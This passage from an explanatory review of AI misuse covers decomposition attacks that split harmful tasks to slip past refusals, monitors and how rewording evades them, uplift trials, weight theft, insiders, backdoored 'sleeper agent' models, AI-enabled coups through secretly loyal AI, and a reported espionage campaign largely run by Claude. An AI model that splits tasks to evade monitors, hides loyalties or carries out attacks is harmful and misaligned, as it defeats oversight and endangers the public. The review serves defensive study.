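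### Whether splitting really helps an attacker

Splitting a task well takes some understanding of it, which an amateur may lack. Experts wrote the splits that Isak and Dressman tested, but small models did the splitting for Jones and colleagues' hacking scripts and Brown and colleagues' biology questions. Brown and colleagues improved one of these models by training it on harmless exam questions, though it still did not know the biology. They suggest that a weak model can be a cheap, imperfect substitute for a non-expert. It is probably a better substitute for someone answering a written question than for someone in a laboratory who has to notice a problem and work out what to ask next.

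Another objection is that mistakes build up when someone reassembles the parts. In *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), splitting and reassembling mathematics problems lowered accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points for three small models from 2026 and 34 for three older models. Brown and colleagues likewise found that splitting lowered accuracy on questions a model was willing to answer whole. But even an unreliable answer helps an attacker whom the model would otherwise refuse. The mistakes matter less if the attacker can find them. A faulty script usually fails when someone runs it, while an error in a long physical procedure may stay hidden until the end.

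The objection that the attacker could have found the parts elsewhere is harder to dismiss. People made incendiary devices long before chatbots existed, so Isak and Dressman's success rates measure how often guardrails failed, not how much the models helped the attacker. Brown and colleagues handle this better because they filtered out questions that weak models could answer. But they used only Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B for this, and did not check whether a web search could answer the remaining questions. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that open models are catching up with commercial ones. An attacker with a better open model may need less help from a guarded one, so the same split may give less uplift.

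Decomposition met all three conditions for an exploitable blind spot on the 50 biology questions, at least against the weak models of 2025. It is much less certain to meet them for a whole weapons project, which needs more than correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

### Keeping track of a user

A company that can link a user's conversations can look for parts that add up to something harmful. Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from each simulated user's history and judged them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86. With the trained version of Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The monitor still produced many false positives when an attacker mixed in a large number of harmless requests, because the company then had to flag more innocent users to catch the same attacks.

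Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, uses experts' lists of the components of each known attack and records which components a user has obtained from the model across all conversations. It caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each conversation separately. Magnet only works for attacks the experts have listed, so it has the same kind of blind spot as a classifier trained on too few harms.

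Giving a monitor the full history does not necessarily help. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested three monitors on 26 attacks spread over many conversations, then used an AI model to reword the most suspicious conversations to look like authorised work.

| What the monitor read | Attacks caught before rewording | After rewording | False alarms in 14 difficult harmless cases |
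|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| The full history | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| The 50 highest-ranked messages | 25 | 19 | 3 |

Azarafrooz attributes the misses to harmless messages drowning out the attack. Lack of space does not explain them, because the full history easily fit within the amount of text the model could read. The test was small and used monitors from only one model family, but it suggests that choosing what to keep matters more than keeping everything.

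Monitors also have to act in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents and tested 17 monitor set-ups. The monitors it proposed, which judged the agent's actions, scored an AUC of 0.95 at telling harmful split tasks from harmless ones. But every monitor was poor at raising its first alarm after the agent's first harmful step and before the task was complete. A late alarm may help a company ban the account, but the data may already have been stolen. Each transcript contained a single conversation, so the test does not show whether monitors would raise alarms in time when a task is split across several.

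None of this shows how well the largest companies monitor their own users. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports that there is no public evaluation of their in-house monitoring systems. Brown and colleagues do cite a real campaign in which hackers split their work into plausible requests, and Anthropic identified and banned the accounts involved.

### Accounts that a company cannot link

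All of these monitors depend on the company knowing which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who use accounts that the company cannot connect. Suppose three accounts ask for parts A, B and C of a harmful task. They might belong to one attacker, or to three strangers who each need one part for ordinary work. If the company's records look identical in both cases, any rule it applies to them will make the same decisions in both. A better classifier cannot help, because the records don't show who will combine the answers.

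Sun and colleagues prove that this limit applies even to a defender with unlimited computing power who knows exactly what each request could contribute to. The defender can still do well by being stricter with new accounts if the attacker's accounts are new and ordinary customers who ask for such parts have established ones. This stops working if those customers also use new accounts, or if the attacker can try again after being blocked.

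A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the attacker's requests look just like ordinary ones, and the company is willing to block 1% of ordinary requests by mistake. If the decisions are independent, all four parts of a task get through about 96% of the time (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96). If the attacker can retry each blocked part once, this rises to more than 99.9%.

Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 computing tasks, with about four parts each on average, and on 11,393 ordinary requests for the same parts. They required each defence to block no more than 1% of those ordinary requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. None stopped the attacks while staying within these limits. On kinds of task the defences had not seen before, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

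The result depends on accounts being easy to open and hard to link. Brown and colleagues point out that opening new ones takes effort, may require new payment details, and can look suspicious. Companies can make this harder with identity checks. According to *free tokens for sale*, a post by the security company Okta, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new users for a government-issued ID and a live selfie.

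### Privacy and competing providers

Checks that link conversations over months also affect the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. *Whistledown* (2025), which proposes a privacy tool, warns that a provider could use someone's prompt history to track their activities, relationships, locations and interests. Keeping that history for safety reasons exposes it to leaks and other uses.

False positives are another drawback. If half of Isak and Dressman's test cases were attacks, their results imply that Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. With the same accuracy on a service with a million users, 100 of them attackers, it would catch 75 attackers and flag about 36,000 innocent people, whose conversations somebody might then read. The real false positive rate could be lower, because the harmless cases included failed attacks, which look more suspicious than ordinary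 use. But even a rate of 0.1% would mean flagging about 1,000 innocent people.

*BinaryShield* (2025) describes companies where privacy rules prevent even their own AI services from sharing users' prompts with each other. It proposes that a service that detects a prompt injection should share a coded fingerprint of it, so that other services can recognise similar attacks without seeing the original text. This helps when at least one service can recognise the attack, but the parts of a split task may look ordinary to every service, so none would have a reason to create a fingerprint.

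The same problem limits cooperation between companies. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that, where appropriate, it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners about the operations it disrupts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a dedicated organisation for exchanging such information. Both approaches help once somebody has noticed an attack. To find a task split between providers, companies would have to compare requests that none of them considers suspicious, which would mean sharing ordinary customers' conversations with competitors.

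Intermediaries make the comparison harder. Okta describes resellers that give customers access to several companies' models and can hide who those customers are. An AI company may then see only the reseller's account, with many people's requests mixed together.

Even complete sharing between companies would not cover models that people run on their own computers. In Jones and colleagues' experiments with code and hacking scripts, freely downloadable models did the malicious part of the task. If an attacker ran such a model privately, the companies would have records of only the innocent part.

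## Trials with people, and whose abilities they measure

The experiments on jailbreaks and split tasks measured whether models gave harmful answers, but not whether people could use those answers. Researchers test that with uplift trials, randomly assigning people to work with or without a model and comparing how well the two groups do.

### How an uplift trial works

The comparison group usually has the internet but no AI. The task is a safe stand-in for the harmful one, such as producing a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Researchers also choose an endpoint, the result that counts as success. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple measure called the uplift ratio:

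U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. The ratio depends on who takes part. A professional virologist who can already complete the task can show little improvement on a pass-or-fail measure, even if the model saves months of work. A beginner has more room to improve but may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. The result therefore applies to similar people doing the same task with the same model.

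Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the AI alone, to see whether the people contribute anything.

Few developers had run trials with people by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with one. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Laboratory trials were also rare, though *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory.

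### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they were new to laboratory work but not necessarily to science. They resemble the people with basic technical backgrounds in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons.

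The five tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants practised measuring small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured RNA. The middle three tasks made up the core sequence. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which participants had used AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so those guardrails could not limit the help participants got.

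Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it. That difference was just short of statistical significance overall, but significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks, which they had not planned to do. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI lowering the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubling it. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which suggests that it got some benefit.

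The trial could easily have missed a sizeable effect on the core sequence. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 500 people in each group for a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

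Even so, the trial is useful evidence against a very large effect, at least for typical novices on a single task with mid-2025 models. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest uplift a trial might need to detect for safety purposes. The top of Hong and colleagues' interval is about half that.

Records from the trial help explain why AI did not help more. When participants were assembling DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. People with AI requested materials sooner than those without it but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Over the weeks, people with AI came to find it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

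A real attacker might do better than these participants, who had only four hours of training in using AI and were not allowed to study between sessions. But the participants were also spared setting up a laboratory, obtaining materials and joining the separate tasks into a complete project. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

### Better plans and unfinished experiments

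The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an effect that seems much larger. Non-experts wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The figure of 4.7 is larger than Hong and colleagues' 1.4 partly because it compares odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of people wrote a feasible protocol without AI, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% did so with it, or 2.7 times as many. Similarly, AI multiplied the success rate for growing cells by about 1.25 but the odds by about 1.8.

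The tasks also differ. A model can write most of a protocol, but it cannot handle the cells. Suppose only 5% of novices with a feasible protocol can carry it out. In the example above, 1% of people without AI and 2.7% of people with it would then finish the experiment. In groups the size of Hong and colleagues', that would be about one person without AI and two with it. AI could therefore make plans much better without a laboratory trial of that size detecting any difference.

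The Institute adds that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells. The Institute gives no figures or comparison group, so readers can't tell how many of those novices would have succeeded without the model. More motivated novices might also have both used the model more and worked harder.

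### Actors who start with different resources

Novices lack many things that other threat actors already have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the American think tank CSIS, compares an actor's expertise, money, equipment and contacts to a ladder. The actor must climb to a gate, where a particular harm becomes feasible. AI can add rungs, but novices, experts, organisations and states start with different parts of the ladder already built.

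For example, a model can explain how to enrich uranium but cannot supply the uranium or the centrifuges. An ordinary person with that explanation is still far from building a bomb, whereas a state with nuclear engineers and civilian reactors might benefit from help with design and purchasing. CSIS also describes researchers who used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 and got 16 working viruses. They needed specially adapted models, a laboratory and their own expertise, so the same AI would have been much less useful to a novice.

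The ladder is an analogy and does not measure how much AI helps anyone, but it explains why researchers cannot scale a novice result up or down for experts. A lack of hands-on skills held back Hong and colleagues' participants, but a working virologist already has those skills. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that AI's effect on the cell-growing task depended on prior biology experience, but they had recruited only people with very little of it.

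### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic has tested unguarded versions of its models with biologists who have PhDs but no experience with biological weapons. Anthropic gave them 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, according to the system card released with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

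The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, while the 10 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also wrote significantly better protocols than 6 people who had only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and Anthropic stresses that even a perfect one would be hard for experts to carry out.

Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures over five runs, about the same as the biologists who used it. This suggests that the biologists' training added little to the written protocols, although the model had extra tools in its solo runs. An amateur who copied out the model's protocol might do about as well on paper. But all these groups were small, and in an earlier trial people with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than with the newer Opus 4.6.

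In June 2026, Anthropic reported that people with more scientific expertise got more out of Claude Mythos 5, but one of its exercises complicates this finding. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using AI, and each team of two designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists outperformed all three teams with plant disease specialists. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the teams with plant disease specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell which teams had written which plans.

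Each exercise had only five or six teams, so neither ranking is reliable. Both exercises suggest that AI can help a trained biologist work in an unfamiliar field, which matters for threat models that include scientists without weapons experience. They provide little evidence about how much AI would help an untrained person.

In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Members of Anthropic's science and technology staff also tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help. Graders rated their plans only marginally feasible, and the staff said they needed their own subject knowledge to ask useful questions. This fits Hong and colleagues' suggestion that novices struggle to recognise mistakes and choose follow-up questions.

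Labels such as "non-expert" can hide large differences between these studies. Anthropic describes one of its chemistry exercises as a "non-expert PhD exercise", so its non-experts may have far more scientific training than Hong and colleagues' undergraduates. Anthropic also measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, so a model that shows large uplift may add much less to what competitors' models can already do.

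Anthropic concluded that an unguarded Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that neither it nor Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare specialists described in its threshold for new weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that this judgment about Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on exercises with people, who sometimes disagree widely. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero out of four. With so few experts, inviting different ones could noticeably change the result.

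None of these exercises tested experts in a laboratory or reproduced a state weapons programme. Barnett and Thiergart note that the full abilities of states are classified. Outside evaluators therefore do not know what a state could do without AI, so they cannot calculate its uplift.

### Hacking scores and real attackers

In computer security, a model can often do the work itself, so evaluators can test it without human participants. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that the resulting scores alone are weak evidence of danger, because risk also depends on whether attackers would adopt the tool and how much harm they would do with it. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that saves money, reaches more victims, requires little skill or avoids detection. The harm depends on who the attackers are and whether AI enables new kinds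 of attack or lets more people take part.

Language models can write convincing phishing emails cheaply, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing emails may not have been what limited scammers, though they acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write obvious scams on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, testing how convincing a model's emails are measures the wrong skill.

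Lukošiūtė and Swanda make a similar criticism of research on image classifiers. Researchers have published thousands of papers on images altered to fool these classifiers, but the two found no documented case of criminals using computed alterations to cause harm in a working system.

They also tested three models on 100 requests that a hacker might make during ordinary work, such as fixing a faulty script. They wrote two versions of each request, one neutral and one that revealed the malicious purpose. For comparison, they used openly malicious requests from HarmBench, an existing collection.

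| Model | Answered HarmBench requests | Answered requests with the purpose revealed | Answered neutral requests | Correct on neutral requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

A developer who tested refusals only with HarmBench would have greatly overestimated how often these models refused to help hackers. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the overall risk as moderate. The models could speed up familiar techniques for people who already had some skill, but they did not enable complete novices to carry out a whole attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda made this judgment from their list of factors, without testing any human users.

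That judgment has become less accurate about novices because models have become much better at working alone. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete unaided was doubling at least every eight months and had passed one hour by mid-2025. In 2025 it also tested the first model to complete a task that normally requires more than ten years of experience. CSIS argues that AI can now carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, so the user's skill matters less than in biology. The method of asking who would use an ability and what they would gain still applies.

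### The case for cheap tests

Vaccaro and colleagues want more trials with people but concede that automated tests are fast and repeatable. Evaluators can run an automated test as soon as a new model appears and compare its results with those of earlier models on the same tasks. Researchers struggle to run trials fast enough to keep up with new models. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models while the trial was still running.

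Automated tests can also give early warning of abilities that nobody yet knows how to misuse. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that people cannot reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, but argue that researchers still have to prioritise. The absence of a warning is weak reassurance, however. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a dangerous ability could emerge at the same time as the milder ones that evaluators expected to see first.

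A skilled attacker may also get more out of a model than a standard test does. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving one model's instructions and tools, which raised the model's score on the institute's hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A novice might not know how to make such improvements.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using cheap tests to decide when an expensive trial is necessary. Researchers would estimate the uplift ratio from a model's scores on several automated tests:

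U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a test score, and each β is a weight calculated from earlier trials. Researchers would then run a new trial as an occasional check or when the predicted uplift became worrying. This would save a lot of time, but calculating reliable weights requires many comparable trials, and Vaccaro and colleagues themselves find that existing trials are scarce and inconsistent. Weights calculated from trials with novices might also mispredict the uplift for experts.

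### Errors in both directions

A model's expert-level score can make novices who use it seem more dangerous than they are. Mythos 5 scored 56% on a set of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 22.1%. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on the same questions, but about 95% of the people who used those models failed to complete the core sequence. Newer models may help novices more, but the score alone cannot show by how much.

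Conversely, a trial with novices can fail to detect a danger from experts. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack, and 10 experts each have a 1 in 20 chance. A model that doubled everyone's chances would add 0.1 expected attacks by novices and 0.5 by experts. A trial with a few hundred novices would probably record no successes with or without the model, so it would reveal neither increase.

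The novices could still be the greater danger. If the model made them ten times as likely to succeed and did not help the experts, it would add 0.9 expected attacks. To decide which case is closer to reality, researchers would need laboratory trials with experts, much larger trials with novices, and an estimate of how many people in each group would attempt an attack.

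## Insiders, company leaders and states in scenario studies

Researchers cannot run trials with some adversaries, such as an intelligence agency trying to steal a model or a chief executive trying to take over a country. For these cases they use scenarios, in which they work out step by step what the adversary would have to do and ask what would stop them.

A scenario can show that a route to harm is possible, but not how likely anyone is to take it or succeed. Detail can make an unlikely plan sound convincing, even though every added step is another chance to fail. A plan with five steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, works about a third of the time.

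Scenarios are more reliable for identifying which guardrails an adversary would still face. The table below applies this to three adversaries. Its entries are inferred from how the guardrails work, not from test results.

| Guardrail | State with stolen weights | Employee with privileged access | Leader authorised to use unguarded models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Applies until the state trains it away | Applies unless the employee can use a version without it | Applies only if internal versions also refuse |
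| Classifiers | Gone | Apply only if internal tools have them | The leader can order staff to switch them off |
| Monitoring | Gone | Internal logs may reveal misuse | Helps only if someone independent reads the logs |
| Approval by colleagues | Gone | May block access to the weights | Helps only if the leader cannot overrule them |

### A state that steals the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the most detailed study of theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of leading AI companies. They divided attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and listed 38 ways to attack, including password cracking, bribery of staff and armed break-ins. With the experts' help, they scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker.

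They then defined five security levels, one for each category of attacker. Each protective measure generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it guards against.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations and similar institutions |
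| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions |

Eight of the 38 attacks are probably infeasible for the three weaker categories of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. A company could therefore fully meet SL3 without any specific defence against these eight. RAND also concludes that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from others. The jailbreak experiments produced similar results for guardrails.

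The scores describe a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security, not how likely a state is to steal from a particular AI company. If one operation had a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. The experts disagreed more about strong attackers than weak ones, and RAND suspects that its assessments may be too low because many of the most advanced attacks never become public.

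According to RAND, a state that steals a model's weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights might reveal. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per about 750 words, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. State-backed hackers have already used commercial models through ordinary accounts, but the developer could block their requests and ban them, which it could not do with a stolen copy.

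Removing dangerous material from the training data can still offer some protection after a model's weights are stolen, because the model may never have learned that material. But a state with its own specialists could teach the model some of what was missing, so the main defence is still to prevent the theft.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that the protections it had once planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. It had expected from the start that a single company would struggle to prevent misuse by states, and had hoped governments would see the danger in time and help. By 2026 it judged that they had moved slowly. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion because it was explaining why it had relaxed its commitments. However, it cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was not yet possible, which supports the conclusion.

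*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to set out detailed requirements for Security Level 5, and cites government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence and for equipment that leaks electromagnetic signals. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it. The programme would take two to three years of coordination between US agencies and cover hardware, software, people, buildings and security operations.

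*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. This is an outsider's estimate, and companies do not publish enough detail for anyone to check it. If it is right, they are prepared for criminals but not for a determined state. Reaching SL4 would still be worthwhile because it would force states to use their scarcest people and methods.

### An employee with privileged access

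RAND's third category includes both employees and cybercrime syndicates, but an employee is already past many of the defences that a syndicate would have to break. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how feasible it is to bribe staff, extort them or plant a job candidate, but they generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk. A state can use any of these methods, so a company that plans separately for foreign spies and unhappy staff may miss a spy who recruits an unhappy employee.

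The employee's most obvious option is to copy the weights. Limits on data transfers make this harder only if they cover every copy. *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, says developers sometimes keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this will probably become less common.

Know-how is harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the techniques behind AI progress and lists 44 ways of obtaining them. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of these techniques, and limits on file transfers would not prevent that. The recipient would still need data and a lot of computing power to train a model, so this kind of leak is most useful to a state or a rival company. The new model would have none of the original developer's guardrails.

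An employee can also do harm without taking anything. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which they have not trained to refuse, for testing and research. An employee with access to one doesn't need a jailbreak. The remaining protections are ordinary internal controls, such as access limits and usage logs. Anthropic plans to use AI to search its development logs, which could help guard against misuse by the privileged employees its ASL-3 security standard left out. But the search will find only what the logs record, and an employee who knows how it works has an advantage over an outsider in evading it.

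The last option is to alter the model itself. A hidden change to the model can affect everyone who uses it afterwards, whereas a jailbreak lasts for one session. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and evaluators who did not know what triggered it could easily have judged the models safe. But the researchers planted the behaviour openly in their own experiment, so the result does not show that an employee could do the same at a large company without colleagues noticing.

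### A leader who needs no jailbreak

Controls on employees depend on somebody above them wanting the controls to work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider what happens when the person at the top is the threat. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, they argue that AI more capable than people across most kinds of work could let one person or a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

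The argument starts from the fact that anyone who stages a coup has always needed other people. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the government running, and any of them might refuse or warn others. In an invented example, a plot needs 100 people, each with a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is about 0.6%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to 77%. Replacing people with obedient machines could therefore remove an important protection.

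Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. The table pairs each with the proposed remedies that seem to fit it best, though some would help with more than one.

| Route to power | Example | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems openly loyal to one leader | A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the head of state | Rules against such misuse, and principles for how governments use AI |
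| AI systems with secret loyalties | A company leader builds military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup | Audits for hidden loyalties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers |
| Exclusive access to powerful AI | A few officials keep the best systems for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to themselves | Sharing access among several groups, and more government oversight of AI projects |

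User-facing safeguards do little to block any of these routes. A company leader can tell staff to provide a helpful-only model or exempt an account from the classifiers. Security against theft does not help either, because the leader already has permission to use the model. A government might also take control of a company's systems under its own laws.

The argument depends on AI much more capable than today's. For the first two routes, the AI would also have to control enough physical force, or enough of the government, to replace the people who might refuse. Rival companies and other governments might have similar systems and resist. Past coups are weak evidence of how often such a plot would succeed, because none involved AI like this. The study makes a good case that the danger is possible, but gives no reliable way to compare its likelihood with that of a terrorist attack or a theft.

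The remedies also have weaknesses. Rules need enforcers whom the leader can't dismiss at will, and the *Sleeper Agents* experiment suggests that auditors could miss a hidden loyalty. Sharing powerful systems more widely makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal. A company can reduce that problem by letting others use a model without giving them its weights.

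### Whether refusals could restrain a chief executive

Some safety researchers conclude that refusals and classifiers do nothing to stop a chief executive from misusing a company's own AI. They think the most serious misuse is the kind the company has authorised, which no security measure can prevent. They add that people often justify work on AI misuse by pointing to terrorists, then speak as if the same work dealt with misuse by the powerful. If so, people may be falsely confident about a threat the safeguards do not cover.

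Others reply that refusals could help if they were hard to jailbreak. The standard model would then probably refuse to help a chief executive with a takeover, so the executive would need a helpful-only version. The company could require several people to approve access to that version, which would give them a chance to object.

Strong refusals would also make it easier to supervise a leader who uses AI all day. The company could let the leader use the standard model freely for everyday work and concentrate on supervising the few versions that do not refuse. If the standard model were easy to jailbreak, the company would have to restrict or inspect all of that work, and the leader would get much less done.

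For this to work, the refusals must apply to the versions people use inside the company, and no single person should be able to remove them by retraining the model or switching to another. The colleagues who approve exceptions must be able to say no without losing their jobs. The refusals must also cover attempts to seize power, because FAR.AI's results for Grok suggest that a model can become much better at resisting requests about biological weapons without improving in other fields.

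Refusals would help much less when each request looked like normal work. A government that wanted to monitor dissidents could ask for software that sorts messages or recognises faces, which also has innocent uses. Controls on insiders would not help if the people in charge had approved the project. Refusals can still have some effect against a leader, but how much depends on who can change the model.

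### Outside evaluators as a way in

Independent evaluators could check whether a company's internal controls work, but giving them access to a model also gives attackers another way to reach it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine this problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the think tank RUSI. They drew on 39 experts, mainly through three workshops, and rated how much each type of access could contribute to each of several dangers. The table lists the dangers they rated high for six types of access.

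| What the evaluator can do | Dangers rated high |
|---|---|
| Ask the model questions | Getting past its guardrails |
| Read its internal workings | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Change its internal workings | Tampering; getting past its guardrails; real-world attacks; access that continues after the evaluation |
| See its training data | Learning enough to build a similar model; accidental exposure |
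| See test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Use its computing infrastructure | Stolen passwords or keys; access that continues after the evaluation |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internal workings the riskiest type of access overall. Asking the model questions and seeing its test results are among the least risky, but enough answers can help someone copy the model through distillation, and test results can reveal known weaknesses. A developer's threat models could also help an attacker choose a target.

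Someone else could misuse an evaluator's access by stealing a password or using an account that the developer forgot to close when the work ended. Mistakes can be just as damaging. In February 2023, Meta gave LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a case reported in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

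These cases show that outside access can go wrong, but they do not show how often evaluators cause leaks. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of their threats are hypothetical, that their ratings are only indicative, and that not all of their real examples involve evaluations. Google supported the project, and AI companies have commercial reasons to limit what outsiders see, though the experts also included evaluators and researchers.

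Many of the recommended protections are standard in computer security. Developers can require physical security keys, give evaluators only the access each test needs, and make accounts expire automatically. Evaluators can vet their staff and agree to report breaches. Developers and evaluators still have to agree on what access is appropriate. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of a May 12 event, found no shared working definition of access, risk or suitable safeguards.

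Restricting access too tightly would leave a different gap. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to check companies' claims about whether people could lose control of their models. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty in a model might also need to examine its internal workings, a type of access that Hurel and colleagues rate as a high theft risk. Developers can reduce this conflict by having auditors work in a secure environment that prevents them from copying files out.

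## Real attacks and incidents in 2025 and 2026

Since late 2025, companies and security researchers have published records of how some adversaries used commercial AI models. In several incidents from 2026, the adversary was an AI system that its developers or outside evaluators were testing.

### A spying campaign that posed as security work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September of that year. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 targets worldwide, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself.

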